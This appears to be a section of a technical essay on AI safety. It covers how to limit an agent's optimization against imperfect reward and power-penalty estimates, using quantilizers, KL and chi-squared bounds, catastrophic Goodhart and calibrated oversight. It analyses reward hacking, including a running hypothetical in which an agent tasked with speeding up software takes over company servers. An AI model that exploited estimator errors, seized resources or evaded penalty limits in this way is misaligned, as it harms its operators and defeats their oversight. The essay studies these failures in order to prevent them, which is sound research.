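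In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) ran a simulation in which they knew the true value of every output. The policy first moved toward the best output and then drifted away, even though they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's behaviour. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and using a larger one helped substantially.

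Their remedy lowers the score of outputs whose score is likely to fall at the next refit. A practical version estimates the fall from the change between the last two versions of the reward model. In a test with a small language model, a judge preferred this version's answers to those of the ordinary loop in 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A version with access to the true preferences reached 63%. The equivalent for a power penalty would be to raise P̂ further for actions whose estimate had just gone up. This might speed up the correction of known exploits, but it wouldn't affect an action like grab before someone tried it.

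The loop can also keep exposing new errors without repeating any. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which rules closed loopholes one at a time. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the best scores leveled off early but the number of loopholes kept growing, because many patches blocked one form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact. Corrections to a table of Q-values must eventually end, since a gridworld with 40 states and five actions has only 200 entries, but there is no such limit for a neural network in a large environment.

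A flat score and accuracy on a fixed test set are therefore both poor evidence that the loop has converged. Baldo and colleagues' original reward model had a test accuracy of 78.5%, and the retrained one 78.6%. A more informative test is to apply each estimator to the next policy's data before refitting. If refitting hardly changes P̂ on that data, the policy has stopped finding errors that the new data can reveal. The data must include agents pursuing the auxiliary rewards. Otherwise, the loop will appear to have converged if no agent has pressed the button.

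The states that successive policies visit should also converge, because Ross and Bagnell can extend their guarantee to the last policy only if they do. A designer could then train several new policies from scratch against the final estimator and see whether any finds a new exploit. In an environment small enough to compute P, the exploitation gap should stay, for several rounds in a row, close to that of a policy trained on the exact penalty. Even if all these checks pass, the result holds only for the amount of training tested. In every round Wolf and colleagues ran, the reward model's scores diverged from the judge's again once the policy had moved far enough from where it started.

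## Limiting how hard the estimate is optimized against

Even a well-refitted estimator has errors that enough optimization can exploit, so a designer may also want to limit the optimization. The agent can choose at random among several actions with high estimated scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, or the designer can penalize it for behaving very differently from a reference policy. These methods don't correct the estimator's errors, but they can reduce how often the agent acts on them.

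### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known method of this kind, the quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks a reference policy's actions by estimated score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The reference policy might be the range of actions a person would take in the same situation. If q is 0.05, the agent picks from the top 5% of that range, and common actions remain more likely than rare ones. If q is 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the reference policy might take.

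Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked part of π₀ and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Now let u(a) be the underestimation P − P̂ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying both sides by u(a) and adding up over all actions gives

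Σ π(a) · u(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · u(a)

The expected underestimation is therefore at most 1/q times its average under the reference policy. If q is 0.05 and that average is 0.01, the expected underestimation is at most 0.2. The bound holds for any pattern of errors, even if the penalty is most underestimated for the actions with the highest task reward.

The bound counts only underestimates because errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel. Suppose the estimated penalty is 10 too low for half of all actions and 10 too high for the other half. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 might choose only from the actions whose penalties are underestimated. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if errors can have either sign and any size, a limit on their average protects only an agent that imitates the reference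 policy exactly.

The same derivation works with the exact penalty P in place of u, so the quantilizer's expected exact penalty is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This bound doesn't depend on the estimator's accuracy.

Comparing only a few plans has a similar effect. If an agent draws n plans from the reference policy and takes the best-looking one, no plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was under that policy. Choosing among 20 plans therefore has the same bound as a q of 0.05.

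### The cost in task reward

In the example of the agent that speeds up a company's software, 1% of its plans take over the servers. These have an estimated score of 1.9 and a true score of −3. Suppose the rewards of the other plans, which rewrite code, are evenly spread between 0 and 1. A quantilizer would then get these results:

| q | Chance of taking over the servers | Average underestimation | Average reward when rewriting code | Average true score |
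|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 4.9 | None | −3.0 |

The average true score is highest when q is a little above 0.25, but the designer would need the exact penalty to know this. The Goldilocks result for proxy rewards does not solve this problem either.

A quantilizer loses much more task reward when good plans are rare. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the reference policy's plans completes a difficult task. With a q of 0.05, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most 0.2% of the time. Raising this to 50% requires a q of 0.0002, which also allows rare exploits to become up to 5,000 times as likely, so the expected underestimation can be 5,000 times the reference policy's average.

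The reference policy also has to be safe. If it takes over the servers in 5% of its plans, a quantilizer with a q of 0.05 may do so every time. MIRI notes that quantilizers work poorly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. But if the reference policy almost never seizes resources, a quantilizer is unlikely to either. Likewise, if the reference policy almost never builds a second agent to maximize the score, a quantilizer is unlikely to get around the limit that way.

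MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the chance of an outcome can be multiplied by 1/q at every step. Suppose a room opens only after eight particular moves, and the reference policy picks each move at random from five, so its chance of opening the room is one in 390,625. If the agent quantilizes each move separately with a q of 0.5, that chance can rise 256-fold, to about one in 1,500. With a q of 0.2, the agent takes the best-looking move every time, so it can open the room in every episode. If it quantilizes over complete sequences of moves with a q of 0.5, the chance can at most double. But ranking complete sequences is harder, because the agent has to predict the results of its later moves before making the first.

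Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where the agent's reward differed from the designer's goal. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In another, a car was supposed to climb out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game where the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

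On all three tasks, quantilizers achieved the true goal better than agents trained to maximize the given reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, with a q of 0.01, and were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These results are a weak test of the theory, because Taylor's guarantee applied in theory only to the pinball game and the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers. They do show that limiting optimization can prevent an exploit without improving on the reference policy.

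### Penalties on distance from the reference policy

Developers of language models more often limit optimization by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) · log( π(a)/π₀(a) )

The policy maximizes its expected score minus β times this distance, which leads to the e^(score/β) weighting of standard language-model training.

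Unlike a quantilizer, the KL penalty favors the highest-scoring actions over others that score nearly as well. In the server example, with a β of 1, the agent takes over the servers 4.6% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.58 when it rewrites code. The quantilizer with a q of 0.25 takes over the servers slightly less often and earns 0.88 when it rewrites code. The KL penalty does worse here because the server plans have much higher estimated scores than any other plan.

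*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps, points out that KL distance isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is. Taking over a server and using an unusual variable name could be equally far from the reference policy. The paper adds that the right penalty strength is hard to judge, especially if overseers can't tell when the agent is exploiting its reward.

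The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's actions, so a policy can make one rare action far more likely while barely increasing the divergence. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would have a q of about 0.92 and could make the action at most 9% more likely.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

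*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in a learned reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the error exceeds t with probability t^−2.5. A policy can raise its average score by making these large errors more likely:

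| Size of error | Original probability | New probability | Increase in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 100 | About 17 | 0.12 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | About 17 | 0.0002 |

The policy can get the same increase in score with a much smaller KL divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. In the second case, it behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its results apart from these rare actions hardly change. This doesn't work with an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is e^−t. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 to 1 in 100 then requires a KL divergence of about 10 for an increase in score of about 10, and exploiting even larger errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for that increase.

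Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the learned reward rises without limit while the true value is no better than the reference policy's. Other policies also score highly, so training may not find the ones in their proof. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit.

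Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models to see which case applies in practice. Most of the evidence suggested light tails. A search for sequences of text with extreme rewards found only small gains, and the sequences were so improbable that using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that language models overoptimize learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of the true value.

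The standard AUP penalty can't produce catastrophic Goodhart if the task reward R is bounded, because the penalty is never negative and so the estimated score can't exceed R. But a small KL divergence still doesn't rule out a large gain in power.

### The χ² bound

Wachi and colleagues use a measure that reacts more strongly than KL when a rare action becomes common. Their coverage coefficient is

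C = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a)

It is 1 if the policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on actions that are rare under π₀. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If a share κ of the reference policy's choices is unsafe, Wachi and colleagues prove that

Pr(unsafe choice) ≤ κ + √( (C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) )

If κ is 2% and C is 2, the square root is 0.14, so at most 16% of choices are unsafe. In the paper's setting, the reference policy is the distribution of responses that pass the safety filter. For a power penalty without a filter, the reference policy would be the distribution the agent draws its plans from.

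The proof uses the fact that the covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The first quantity is the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, which has a variance of C − 1. The second is 1 for unsafe actions and 0 for safe ones, which has a variance of κ(1 − κ). Their covariance is the increase in the probability of an unsafe choice.

A quantilizer with a q of 0.5 has a coverage coefficient of 2 and a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The table shows the largest share of unsafe choices that each limit allows at those values.

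| Limit on the policy | If 2% of the reference policy's choices are unsafe | If one in a million is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than twice as likely | 4% | 0.0002% |
| Coverage coefficient of at most 2 | 16% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.69 | 34% | 6.8% |

A policy would approach these worst cases only if unsafe actions had the highest estimated scores. The worst cases matter most for rare gains in power. A KL limit that is as strict as the others for an ordinary quantilizer still allows the one-in-a-million action to become 68,000 times as likely.

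Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that subtracts β/2 times (C − 1) from the expected learned reward. The rule gives no weight to responses below a certain reward, and above it the weight rises linearly instead of exponentially. They limit the reward's range, which keeps C bounded however many candidates the system compares. In their simulation, plain selection became almost certain to pick an unsafe candidate, but this rule prevented most of the increase in that probability.

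With the Skywork reward model, the rule did worse than simply choosing the response with the highest reward. With 256 candidates, 8.7% of the rule's choices were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for the highest-reward choices. Skywork tended to give safe responses higher rewards, so weaker selection lost some of that benefit. Limiting optimization can therefore increase harm if the estimates already favor safe responses. It also can't remove contamination, the unsafe responses that the filter has already accepted, and only limits how much selection amplifies it.

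Other researchers have tried simpler ways to soften selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) chooses randomly among n responses, favoring those with higher learned rewards. In an example with a known true reward, this reduced the harm from overestimates while keeping a competitive balance between reward and KL distance. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds noise to the selection, with σ measuring the amount of noise. If the reward errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σᵣ, the average error of the chosen response approaches σᵣ²/σ as n grows, whereas it would grow without limit if no noise were added.

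The benefit of soft selection depends on how soft it is. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on a robot that chose among 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft one lost most of that gain.

### Raising the penalty weight

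Increasing λ instead of limiting the search can't deter an action with an estimated penalty of zero, and can make that action more attractive by comparison. Suppose a harmless plan earns 1.0 and has a correctly estimated penalty of 0.2, while a dangerous plan earns 0.6 and has an estimated penalty of zero. The harmless plan wins by 0.8 to 0.6 when λ is 1, but the dangerous plan wins by 0.6 to 0.4 when λ is 3.

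*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ automatically in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. Several overseers, which can be small language models, score every action. As in AUP, the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a baseline action, such as doing nothing. After each step, the method observes the harm ℓ, a number from 0 to 1, and updates

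λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

where α is the designer's target for average harm and η is the size of the adjustment. Harm above the target makes the agent more cautious, and harm below it makes the agent less so.

Let λ₀ be the starting value and λ̄ a value at which the agent always chooses the baseline. After T steps, the method guarantees that

average harm ≤ α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / T

The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it assumes that the baseline is harmless and that every other action has a positive penalty. If a dangerous action has an estimated penalty of zero, λ̄ may not exist, and the guarantee fails.

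Very small penalties also weaken the guarantee. Suppose an action has a penalty of 0.01 and a score, before the penalty, that is 1 higher than the baseline's. The agent prefers the baseline only once λ reaches 100. If λ starts at zero, η is 0.1 and α is 0.1, λ could take more than 1,100 fully harmful actions in a row to get there. The second term of the bound falls below 0.05 only after about 20,000 steps, compared with 220 if the penalty were 1.

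The paper also shows how errors in the overseers' scores increase the required λ. If every harmful action should have a penalty of at least κ\*, and the overseers' errors add up to at most σ for any action, the estimated penalty is at least κ\* − 2σ. An agent that can gain at most B over the baseline is then safe once λ reaches B/(κ\* − 2σ). If B is 1, κ\* is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, λ has to be 10, compared with 2 if there were no errors. If σ reaches 0.25, half of κ\*, the lower bound on the estimated penalty is zero, and the result no longer guarantees safety for any λ.

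The method reduced ethical violations in one of the MACHIAVELLI text games. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each checking for a different kind of problem, such as dishonesty or unfairness. Over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate was 21.5% with no penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. The average game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, close to the 35.0 the agent earned by always choosing the baseline.

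A power penalty would be harder to calibrate this way. In the game, another language model identified violations at every step, and the method used its judgments to update λ, but gains in power may do no visible harm until much later. The paper also acknowledges that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Whether an agent has to search for the highest-rated plan

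All these methods start from an agent that looks for high estimated scores and then restrain it. Turner has questioned whether capable agents need to work this way. For example, he cares about his brother but has an imperfect idea of what is good for him. He doesn't expect that becoming smarter would lead him to harm his brother by exploiting those imperfections. He agrees that if he rated an astronomical number of plans and took the top one, that plan could be worse than doing nothing, because the search would favor plans that only looked good. Since he knows this, he wouldn't choose plans that way. Turner later called his presentation of this argument somewhat confused, but still published it.

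One reply is that milder optimization weakens the optimizer's curse without removing it, because any preference for plans that look better favors plans whose errors make them look better. Suppose the exact penalty is the same for every plan, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate out of 1,000, that estimate is too low by 2.6 on average. If it picks at random from the half with the lowest estimates, the estimate is still too low by 0.64 on average, and the bias disappears only if the agent ignores the estimates when choosing.

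The reply is correct about the bias, but Turner argues that the agent can avoid the extreme errors that do the most damage. That seems plausible for an agent that wants to avoid gaining power, since it could recognize a suspiciously low estimate and reject the plan. An agent trained only to maximize R − λP̂ has no such reason, and training can favor exploits even if the agent never compares plans. The designer of such an agent has to limit the optimization during training as well as the search when the agent acts.
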